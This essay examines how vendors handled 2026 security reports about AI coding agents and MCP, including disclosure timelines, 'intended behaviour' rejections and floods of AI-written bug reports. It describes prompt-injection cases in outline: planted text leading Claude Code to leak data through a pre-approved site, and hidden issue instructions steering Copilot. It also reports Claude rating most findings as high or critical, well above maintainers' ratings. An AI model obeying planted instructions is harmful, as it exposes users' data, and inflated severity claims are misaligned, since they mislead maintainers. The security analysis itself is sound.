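### Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-54316

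In an advisory dated 17 June, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in Claude Code. The tool treated every page on one popular website as approved in advance, including pages an attacker controlled, so a planted prompt injection could make it leak data through that site without asking the user. Anthropic thanked Novee for the report and said version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw. The public CVE record followed on 23 June.

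Anthropic wrote that a reliable attack required someone to add untrusted content to what Claude Code was reading. The flaw received a CVE even though it required this kind of prompt injection. The advisory attributes the flaw to the overly broad approval, a specific mistake that engineers could correct even though the model might still follow planted text. Anthropic could have described Guan's finding similarly, by naming the unnecessary commands its review agent could run, but it would first have had to remove those commands.

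Public attention does not seem to explain the announcement. Intruder, a security company that tracks interest in CVEs, listed the flaw as "Not currently trending" even after Novee presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), all three vendors whose agents featured in that research released mitigations.

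When a pinned version has a CVE, its users can find out that it is vulnerable. Red Hat reports in *CVE-2026-54316* that its OpenShift Dev Spaces product includes Claude Code 2.1.138, which is older than the fixed version. It lists the fix as "deferred" and says that no suitable workaround is available. Red Hat's customers remain exposed, but they can use this information to decide whether to stop using the component. Projects that had pinned Anthropic's review agent in 2025 had no such information.

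### Whether disclosure practice changed

Google's practice changed the most. It handled the earlier Gemini CLI report without an advisory, then published detailed instructions for a related problem about six months later. The evidence for a change at Anthropic is weaker, because the company was already publishing advisories for Claude Code in October 2025. Its June advisory shows that it will announce some flaws that depend on prompt injection, but less than three months earlier it had fixed the sandbox flaw without announcing it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, which may lead to a more consistent policy.

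GitHub's clearest change was to its bounty rules, which since July 2026 have generally excluded prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool. Guan's Copilot report might still qualify, because it showed a way around GitHub's own security controls. The user chose to assign the issue to Copilot, but the hostile instructions were invisible on the page, so it would be hard to argue that the user had decided to trust them.

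## Cursor and MCP: reports answered as intended behaviour

A vendor can accept the facts in a report and still decline to fix anything, because it considers the behaviour intended or the risk the customer's responsibility. In 2026, Cursor gave roughly this answer about a flaw in its coding tool, and Anthropic gave it about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The reports came from Mindgard and OX Security, which sell security products for AI and so benefit from alarming findings, but neither Cursor nor Anthropic disputed the basic facts.

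### Mindgard's seven months with Cursor

On Windows, Cursor could run a malicious program planted in a project folder as soon as a developer opened the folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) includes a dated history of the report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm that it received the report |
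| 13 January 2026 | With no confirmation, Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's head of security explains that an automatic invitation to its private HackerOne bounty failed, and invites Mindgard by hand |
| 16 January | The report closes as out of scope, then reopens after Mindgard objects and HackerOne reproduces the flaw |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report |
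| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and hears nothing from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the full details |

The invitation failed, so the report was not in any queue for its first month. Emails did not solve this, but a public post got a reply within two days.

Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing, more than twice the customary 90-day deadline. It gives two counts of the versions Cursor released in that time, "more than 70" and "197+", and does not explain the difference. Even by the lower count, Cursor had many chances to ship a fix.

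The flaw had a CVE three days after Mindgard published its post. VulnCheck, an outside company that can assign CVEs, had reserved the number the day after the post, so Cursor's bounty rules did not keep the flaw out of the CVE system. *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (VulnCheck, 2026), the official record, gives the flaw a score of 8.7 under the current version of CVSS, which counts as high. The record names only version 3.2.16, which Mindgard had tested on 30 April, and VulnCheck last updated it on 28 July, before there was a fix to list. A scanner that looks only for that version would miss the other vulnerable releases.

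### Cursor's shared-responsibility argument

After Mindgard published, Cursor explained its decision in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), a post on its forum. The company argues that customers decide which projects, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into Cursor, while Cursor provides controls to help them manage that trust. Attacks that require something malicious to be there already generally fall outside its bounty. A spokesperson made the same argument in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. The Stack notes that Cursor claims more than 50,000 business customers, so the argument makes many people responsible for deciding what to trust.

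The idea of shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and software that run its service, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, written after AI vendors had dismissed reports from the author's company as out of scope, proposes a similar division for AI. The article treats AI copilots and plugin systems as platforms. Vendors would have to enforce permissions and sandboxing, and customers would have to vet the extensions they install.

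Cursor's argument is reasonable when the customer controls what went wrong. If a developer tells an assistant to run a stranger's installation script, Cursor cannot guarantee that the script is safe. But in this case, the fault lay in how Cursor searched for another program it needed. No customer had chosen that method, and few could have known about it. Under the cloud model, the provider would be responsible for it.

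Cursor also described the practical risk as limited, because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the folder contained a program with a particular name. The Windows requirement reduces the number of people exposed, but the name requirement hardly hinders an attacker, who prepares the folder and can name the files in it.

Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and took responsibility. Mindgard kept asking about a fix after Cursor had apparently decided that the report was out of scope. If Cursor had clearly refused in January, Mindgard could have published then, as Project Zero does when a vendor declines to fix a flaw. Customers would have learned of the risk about six months earlier, although attackers would have too.

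### Mindgard's reply

Mindgard answered in a second post, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026). Mindgard accepts shared responsibility as a principle, but argues that it works only if customers can see the decisions they are responsible for. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to review a change or investigate a bug, and they expect to read the files without running them. Cursor did not warn them or ask for permission.

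Cursor had recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Companies can enforce it on all their machines. But Mindgard points out that the setting is off by default, so it doesn't protect developers who don't know about it. The restricted mode also turns off the AI features, which are the main reason to use Cursor. Mindgard adds that Cursor had not publicly shown that the mode would stop this flaw.

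Mindgard's best evidence is that other developers had already treated the same kind of flaw as theirs to fix. It lists GitPython, Git LFS, Git Credential Manager Core and several other programs, whose developers usually fixed the flaw by making the software look for the program it needed only in trusted locations. These cases involved ordinary software, so the novelty of AI is no reason to judge Cursor by a different standard.

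Cursor's handling of another flaw also weakens its argument that customers are responsible for every project they open. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026) describes this flaw, which a malicious project could trigger. Cursor worked on it with the security company Novee and completed the fix in February, while Mindgard was waiting for news. If Cursor's argument were right, it would have had no more reason to fix this flaw than the one Mindgard reported.

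Mindgard accepts that Cursor may decide which reports earn a reward, but argues that customers' safety is a separate question. A bounty programme has a budget and needs limits, though engineers can still fix a flaw that the programme will not pay for.

### The fix in August

In August 2026, Cursor updated its forum post to tell users to install version 3.13.25 or later, which fixes the problem by no longer looking for the program in the open folder. This is essentially the remedy Mindgard had described. Users do not have to change which projects they open or give up any AI features.

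Cursor fixed the flaw within seven weeks of publication, after seven months of private reporting had produced no fix. It has not said what prompted the change, but publicity is the most likely explanation. The private process had failed to act on the flaw's severity alone. HackerOne had reproduced the flaw in January, so Cursor did not need press coverage to confirm the report.

Publication also put users at risk, because for at least two weeks anyone could copy a very simple attack and there was no update to install. Project Zero's usual defence of publishing unfixed flaws does not apply to a flaw this easy to exploit. Mindgard reduced the danger by explaining how administrators could block the attack, and it advised everyone else to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment.

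### OX Security's "by design" finding

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Before then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each service they wanted a model to use. With MCP, they add a server, a program that gives the model access to a database, a set of files or another resource. In a common arrangement called stdio, the agent tool starts the server on the same machine by running a command stored in the tool's settings.

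In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that many products built on MCP let an outsider choose a command for them to run and so take control of the machine. The researchers traced all these cases to the official MCP code, which runs the command it receives without checking whether it is safe. The affected software included more than 200 open-source projects, and the researchers made more than 30 private reports. They also ran commands on six companies' live services and got a test version of a malicious server into nine of 11 MCP marketplaces.

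The figures in the headline are less solid. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival tool, breaks down the downloads:

- 73 million for Anthropic's MCP kit for the Python programming language
- 57 million for LiteLLM, which depends on the kit
- 22 million for FastMCP, which also depends on it

These download counts add up to 152 million, but one installation can count more than once if a product downloads the kit along with itself. The figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate, and the researchers confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet. A download count shows that many people use the kit, but not how many of them are at risk, which here depends on whether an outsider can influence the settings.

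### Anthropic's answer

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work, said the design "does represent a secure default", and left developers responsible for checking any input that reaches the command. Anthropic later updated its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, with caution, but did not change the design.

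Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes an agent framework, said that the author of each application must check untrusted input. FastMCP said it was following the MCP specification. Google said the problem in Gemini CLI was known and that it had no fix planned soon. Cursor replied that users have to approve the change to their settings. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* covers a different set of flaws and describes how Microsoft rejected one of three reports, saying the behaviour was intended.

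Anthropic's position is partly right. A component built to start programs has to do so, and most programming languages include a similar function. If a website passes a visitor's text to such a function, security teams blame the website, not the language. The MCP project takes this view. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", and the project's security policy warns developers that stdio "is not a sandbox". The CVEs from OX Security's research follow the same division, since each names an application rather than MCP itself.

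"Secure default" is harder to defend. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, knew about the danger and allowed only certain commands, but OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the researchers bypassed this filter in a single step. If developers who understand the risk can get the protection wrong, those unaware of it will probably do worse. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says developers can fairly be held responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's installation resisted the tests. Careful developers can therefore use the default safely, but a good default would also protect less careful ones.

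OX Security suggested that the official code accept only approved commands, or refuse arbitrary commands until the developer switched on a clearly labelled unsafe mode. It also wanted marketplaces to verify who had published each server. It claimed that one change to the protocol could instantly protect every product built on MCP.

That claim is too optimistic, because Flowise's filter was itself a list of approved commands, and a similar list in the official code might fail in the same way. Each product would also have to install the new version, and some that rely on unusual commands would stop working. The unsafe mode seems the better proposal. It would not block an attack by itself, but it would make developers take a deliberate decision that anyone reviewing the code could see.

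The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) offers only indirect support for OX Security's proposals to change the protocol. It warns against treating MCP's risks as isolated problems to patch at the edges, and calls for changes that start with the protocol's design. However, that passage discusses broader risks, such as agents that rely on each other's output without checking it.

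### What downstream projects did

The table below combines the ten flaws with CVEs in OX Security's April announcement and the rejections listed in its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*.

| Response | Products |
|---|---|
| Released a patch | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Added a warning | Upsonic |
| Received a report, with no fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
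| Rejected the report as expected behaviour | MCP itself, LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and others |

Only three of the ten flaws with CVEs had a patch at the time. SecurityWeek reports more than ten patched flaws, which may include some without CVEs. For example, the agent platform Letta fixed its live service but had no CVE. Some of the other projects may have released fixes since April.

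The researchers also reported a flaw in LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, on 11 January. According to OX Security, LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged the report directly on 18 March, 66 days later, despite the researchers' repeated attempts to reach them. Anyone on the internet could connect to more than 915 copies of LangFlow. OX Security rated the flaw critical, but the advisory listed neither a CVE nor a fixed version for LangFlow.

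Vendors that rejected the reports gave three main reasons. Some said their product is meant to let users run code. Others said they only pass commands along, so the developers who use their software are responsible for its security. A third group said they run the commands in a sandbox, where an attacker cannot reach other customers' data. OX Security accepts the sandbox argument but notes that attackers could still use the vendor's computers for their own purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency. That harm is real, but it falls mostly on the vendor, who is entitled to accept it.

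### When "intended behaviour" is a sound answer

Vendors need to be able to give this answer. A command for deleting files deletes files, and nobody should earn a bounty for reporting it. Three questions help to show whether the answer is sound in a particular case:

- Did the user get a visible choice?
- Is the safe setting the default?
- Can anyone downstream repair the problem?

The table applies them to four cases, including the Claude Code mode that edits files without asking, for which Anthropic holds users responsible.

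| Case | Visible choice | Safe default | Repair downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's automatic edits | Yes, the user selects the mode | Yes | Yes, the user can leave the mode |
| Cursor's planted program | No | No, Workspace Trust is off | Workarounds only |
| Commands in the official MCP code | Partly, because developers get no warning in the code | Disputed | Yes, in each application |
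| MCP settings in coding assistants | Often a click, sometimes without the details | Usually | Yes, if the user knows what to refuse |

Anthropic's answer is sound for the automatic edits, but Cursor's answer fails all three tests. Administrators could block the planted program, but only Cursor could change how its software searched for programs.

The coding assistants are harder to judge. OX Security found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one click before an agent could change the MCP settings. Windsurf required none, and it was the only one of the five to receive a CVE from this research. A rule based on clicks is easy to apply, but OX Security says users could approve a change without knowing what it contained.

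The MCP project's guidance sets a better standard. It requires tools that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The guidance may not strictly cover an agent that edits a settings file, but the danger to the user is the same. A developer can fairly argue that the user made a choice if the assistant showed the whole command, but that argument is much weaker if the assistant asked only for permission to edit a file.

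Anthropic had good grounds for saying that the official MCP code worked as designed and did not need its own CVE, but whether the design should change is a separate question. Application developers can fix the problem downstream, as LiteLLM did, but hundreds of projects would have to repeat the work. If each of 200 projects needed one week, the total would be nearly four years of labour, and some projects would still get it wrong. Even ten weeks of work on the shared code would be far more efficient if it removed most of the danger.

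### Why a shared flaw can lack an owner

A command may pass through several organisations' software before it causes harm. The MCP project maintains the official code, a company such as LangChain adapts it, another developer builds an application with that code, and a customer installs it and perhaps connects it to the internet. Each can point to a decision someone else made. Anthropic and LangChain assigned responsibility to application developers, FastMCP cited the specification, and LangFlow's designers had intended people to run it locally.

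Each of these answers may be reasonable for the organisation that gave it, but together they can leave nobody responsible for the overall problem. For example, if 200 products shared a weakness expected to cause $5,000 of harm in each, the total expected harm would be $1 million. But a team that considered only its own product's $5,000 could reasonably put the weakness below more serious bugs.

Vote counts would also hide the problem, because votes on a shared flaw are split between reports to different companies. Duplicate reports split votes in much the same way on Claude Code's tracker, but software is unlikely to match copies filed with different companies.

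CVEs are similarly limited because they cover one product at a time, so an application that nobody has tested gets none even if it has the same weakness. OX Security found at least five earlier CVEs in MCP software, which other researchers had reported as separate problems in 2025 and 2026. Each could look like one developer's mistake until someone compared the reports.

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, about a month before OX Security's first contact. The transfer does not explain the refusal, since the researchers still asked Anthropic for the fix and Anthropic still answered. But it makes it harder for outsiders to tell who could approve a change to the design.

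Under the MCP project's security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the others have the same problem, so that they can publish fixes together. They take faults in the specification to its maintainers. The project also has a Security Interest Group, which checks incoming threats and passes valid ones to the group responsible. These procedures are less useful when the project considers the reported behaviour intended rather than a flaw, and they do not give it authority over LangFlow or any other outside application.

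OX Security therefore did much of the coordination itself by contacting each project. A lone researcher like Mara might not have time to do that. If her key leak came from a component shared by 50 assistants, she could report it to one vendor and leave the other 49 exposed, or spend months writing to all of them.

A vendor could reduce this problem by recording separate decisions on whether the reported behaviour is a vulnerability and whether the design should change. A report judged not to be a vulnerability could still go to a named designer with a deadline for answering. The MCP policy already sends one type of out-of-scope report, about local programs crashing each other, to the public tracker as ordinary issues. That keeps a record, but a serious design problem could still get lost there unless someone had to answer it.

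### Flaws still unfixed in November 2026

Fixes can also be slow when it is clear who should make them. Matthews (2026) reported in Newsweek on 25 November, in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Developers had released fixes for the five it had disclosed publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix.

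Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, attributed the flaws mainly to how developers had used MCP rather than to the protocol. This supports Anthropic's view that application developers carry much of the responsibility, though most of these flaws were different from the one in OX Security's dispute. One flaw, in software from Amazon Web Services, allowed unauthorised operations in a cloud account. Amazon had no reason to dispute responsibility because the mistake was in its own software. It confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked the researcher, Yuval Elbar.

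The backlog is harder to judge because Matthews does not give the exact number of unfixed flaws, their severity or the dates of the reports. Some vendors may have had only a few weeks to fix them, so the figures do not show that vendors missed a 90-day deadline. The contrast between public and private flaws is also weak evidence that publicity speeds up fixes, since Alt Security may have waited for a fix before naming each flaw.

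Alt Security began its research by hand, then used an AI tool to speed up the search. Elbar said the work took three days. Someone at the affected company still had to check each finding, write a fix and release it. Hen said businesses receive so many warnings from different sources that "they can't fix it all".

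## Machine-written reports at Google, Apple and Anthropic

Alt Security's researchers could judge what their AI tool found, but many people who now send security reports lack the knowledge to do so. An AI model will still write them a convincing report, which the developer has to check.

Bounties give people a reason to send reports without checking them. Suppose a report costs $1 in AI fees and one in 100 earns a $500 bounty. Someone who sends 100 reports makes $400 after fees. If each report takes an hour to check, the vendor spends 100 hours to learn of one flaw.

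Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had suspended their paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

### Why a false report takes time to reject

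In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software maintainer writes that many of the reports they received assumed an attacker had already broken in some other way, then presented the ordinary consequences as a new flaw. One assumed that the attacker had stolen the secret key a website uses to sign its cookies. Running the code does not settle whether such a report is valid, because the software may behave exactly as described. The analyst has to work out whether the assumed conditions could ever arise.

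The maintainer recommends asking reporters to demonstrate the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or to give an example of how the conditions it needs could arise. This is a fair test for agent tools too. Mara's report assumes that a coding assistant reads a stranger's text, which happens every day. But Cursor defended its refusal of Mindgard's report on similar grounds. It said the attack needed something malicious to be present already, although developers routinely open projects they did not write. Analysts who constantly see invented conditions may start to reject realistic ones too.

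### How the wait for a real report grows

By 2025, fewer than 5% of reports to curl's bug bounty were valid, down from more than 15% before the surge, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. The table applies rates of 15% and 5% to a hypothetical team that can check 40 reports a week.

| Each week | Before the surge | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 120 |
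| Real flaws among them | 6 (15%) | 6 (5%) |
| Reports checked | 40 | 40 |
| Real flaws found | 6 | 2 |
| Reports added to the backlog | 0 | 80 |

The team works as hard as before but finds a third as many flaws. If it takes reports in order of arrival, the wait for a new report is the backlog divided by the number of reports the team checks each week:

Wait after *t* weeks = 80*t* ÷ 40 = 2*t* weeks

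A real flaw reported ten weeks into the surge therefore waits 20 weeks before anyone looks at it. The wait passes 30 days for reports filed about two weeks into the surge, and 90 days for those filed six and a half weeks in.

The team could triple in size, or it could filter reports before checking them. Suppose a quick filter removes 90% of the false reports but also 10% of the real ones. About 17 reports a week get through, which the team can easily handle, so the backlog stops growing. But the filter also discards about 31 real flaws a year (0.6 a week), without anyone knowing how serious they are. The team could use its spare time to recheck about a fifth of the rejected reports, which would at least show how often the filter makes mistakes.

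In practice, some false reports take only a minute to reject, and analysts can look at the most alarming reports first. The example also assumes that the number of real flaws stays constant. If AI helps people find more real flaws too, the team can still have more work than it can do, even after a filter removes every false report.

### Google's freeze

Since 2022, Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP) has paid outsiders to report flaws in its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of "product vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the software itself. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

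Google had tried a milder remedy first. In March, it warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained made-up accounts of how an attacker would trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach. Google dropped rewards for some less important flaws and began to require better proof for others. Its statement asked for higher-quality proof whether a person or an AI wrote the report, although CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), which quotes the statement, describes the change as a refusal of AI-generated submissions.

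One accepted form of proof was a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual input until they fail. This suits flaws that make a program crash. A prompt injection doesn't cause a crash, so a vendor that required such proof for agent tools would reject reports of some of the tools' most serious flaws.

The stricter rules did not solve the problem, since Google closed the channel about six months later. Requiring proof mainly helps analysts reject unsupported reports quickly, but it does little to stop people from sending them.

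Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes the change as a suspension of the bounty. In fact, Google closed one part of it and left several other channels open:

| Report | Where it can go |
|---|---|
| A flaw in Google's open-source software | Closed since 1 October |
| The same kind of flaw, reported before 1 October | Google will still handle it |
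| A weakness in the supply chain, such as how Google builds and releases the software | OSS VRP |
| A flaw that affects a Google Cloud product | Cloud bounty, for some projects |
| A flaw closely linked to a Google AI product | AI bounty |
| A security improvement to the code | Patch Rewards Program |

Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027, but has not promised to reopen the channel then.

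The freeze probably does not cover Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, even though it is open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, explains that Google directs flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to the AI bounty. If Mara had found her key leak in Gemini CLI, she could therefore still report it there. Users submit complaints about what the model writes through the product's feedback function.

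The freeze is more likely to affect agent tools indirectly, through shared components. Suppose Mara traced the leak to a general-purpose Google library that 50 assistants use. Google advises researchers to look for an effect on its other products and report that instead, so she would have to find an affected Google product even if the 50 assistants belonged to other companies. She could also write a fix and apply to the Patch Rewards Program. A fix shows that the reporter understands the code, but many people who can find a flaw can't repair it.

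Google's remaining bounties are also putting more emphasis on proof. According to an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, the best reports now contain only a way to reproduce the bug and the material needed to validate it. This is a sensible response to AI, which has made long, careful explanations so easy to write that they are no longer a sign of effort. For agent tools, the rule needs to allow for attacks that work only some of the time.

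Google may have difficulty handling real reports as well as false ones. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found both inside and outside the company, and that this affects how it handles Android fixes. GrapheneOS is an outside observer and a frequent critic of Google, so this is weak evidence about Google's internal workload. But Google's own agents do find many real flaws. One has found more than 500 in the company's web applications, Keverenge reports.

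### Apple's cap on open reports

Apple limits how many reports one researcher can have open at once, rather than limiting the types of report. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing another. Apple isn't mainly a maker of agent tools, but its policy shows how a cap can delay a serious report.

Bynario, a seven-person Italian security company, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026, it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. The researchers told the Financial Times that Apple's cap on submissions had held up dozens of reports. TechSpot gives a more precise account, in which the researchers tried to submit five reports and the cap initially blocked those five.

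One of the five concerned a flaw in macOS screen sharing, now CVE-2026-43760, that could let someone with permission to view a Mac remotely take full control of it. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) gives an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. The estimate is rough at best, and the attacker needed some access already, but full control of a computer is about as serious as a result can be.

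Apple told the Financial Times that it had introduced the cap because of a flood of AI-generated claims, and that it had since contacted Bynario. It added that researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time through its security portal. Researchers may therefore not have to wait the full 30 days, provided they know about this option and Apple answers promptly.

Apple can apply a cap without reading any reports, but a blocked report never reaches an analyst who could see how serious it is. Researchers have to decide which findings to send first, perhaps before knowing which is most serious. A cap also restricts a productive team more than a careless person who sends three false reports and gives up, and people may be able to avoid it by opening several accounts. Apple could reduce these problems by counting only rejected reports towards the limit, or by letting researchers replace a minor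 open report with a more serious one.

Bynario's results also show why better filtering is not enough. If most of its 50 findings are real, a team of seven can now produce more valid reports in a month than it used to produce in several years. Apple would have to check those reports and fix the flaws even if it received no false ones.

### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

Anthropic is on the other side of this problem, as a sender. It uses Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

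| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The share of reviewed findings that proved valid is:

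6,009 ÷ 6,376 ≈ 94.2%

This rate is much higher than curl's 5%, and it shows that AI-written reports need not be bad. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. In the same month, Google called the vast majority of the automated submissions it received invalid. Both could be right, because Anthropic uses its strongest models and pays experts to check many of the results, while a bounty also attracts people who do neither.

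The 94.2% includes duplicates of known flaws, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. It also covers only the candidates that the firms had reviewed, a sixth of the total, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

The rise from 91.4% in August is not good evidence that Claude has improved, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the earlier totals as 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. Between the two dates, the number reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. The newly reviewed findings cannot account for all the added confirmations, so someone must have changed earlier verdicts or how they were counted.

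Press accounts also give different numbers of fixes because Anthropic publishes two. The dashboard counted 629 patched flaws, while a separate ledger of individual findings marked 217 as fixed on the same day. The 629, the company's headline figure, counts fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found a similar gap in September, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and could not reconcile the two. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

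Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and its figures support this. By November, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to maintainers. At the pace of the previous ten weeks, the firms would need nearly four years to review them all. Many are probably duplicates or mistakes, so the real task is smaller. But Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report. Checking reports before sending them spares maintainers many false ones, but it also leaves real flaws in a queue that maintainers cannot see.

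Some flaws do not wait. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

Reports then wait again with their recipients. According to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had a patch. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these unpatched reports may be false, and many were too recent for a fix to be overdue.

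Anthropic itself created some of the extra work. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, partly because many of the findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its other findings.

Maintainers cannot rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to read first either, because Claude rates nearly everything as urgent. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know more about how people use it. The gap resembles the one at OpenClaw, where most reports marked "critical" turned out to be invalid.

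### A scanner for maintainers who ask

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project periodically and sends the findings to its maintainers without human review. Core maintainers have to enrol their project. Before the launch, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk.

The scanner moves the slowest step to the maintainers. This works well for some projects, because someone who knows the code may be able to judge a finding in minutes, but it is a poor fit for a project that is already behind. According to Anthropic's information page, *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws.

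Some scanner findings will be wrong, like some of the reports that overwhelmed Google. The difference is that enrolled maintainers have chosen to accept false reports in exchange for earlier warnings.

Anthropic chooses projects partly by popularity, using measures such as stars, copies made by other developers and usage statistics. It also considers exposure to remote attacks and importance to security. Popularity is a more reasonable guide here than on an issue tracker, because it helps to estimate, before anyone has found a flaw, how many people one could harm. But it puts small projects at a disadvantage, and brand new ones do not usually qualify. That could exclude many agent tools, which are often only months old.

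### Thirty days instead of 90

Anthropic is shortening the time between reporting and publishing findings that a person has reviewed. The table shows the time limits for reports sent before and after the new policy takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Before | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
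| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Besides the growing risk that someone else will find the same flaw, Anthropic points out that models can now help to write fixes.

The case for shorter deadlines depends partly on how common rediscovery is. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds a particular flaw. Over 90 days, the chance is about 6% (1 − 0.98³), so keeping the flaw private for that long is fairly safe. At 20% a month, the chance is about 49% over 90 days (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% over 30 days. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery, but its announcement gives no rate.

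A shorter deadline also helps only if the fix comes sooner. If a maintainer needs 60 days whatever the deadline, publishing after 30 gives every attacker a month to use the flaw before it is fixed. If the flaw were kept private for all 60 days, the chance that anyone else had found it would be only 36%, even at the higher rate.

The new policy therefore depends on deadlines getting maintainers to work faster. Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines can do this, but mostly at large vendors with security teams, not among volunteers with thousands of reports waiting.

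Anthropic does try to reduce maintainers' workload. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it labels reports that began with AI, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer disagrees with Anthropic about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. Because maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does, many could get 45 days instead of 30.

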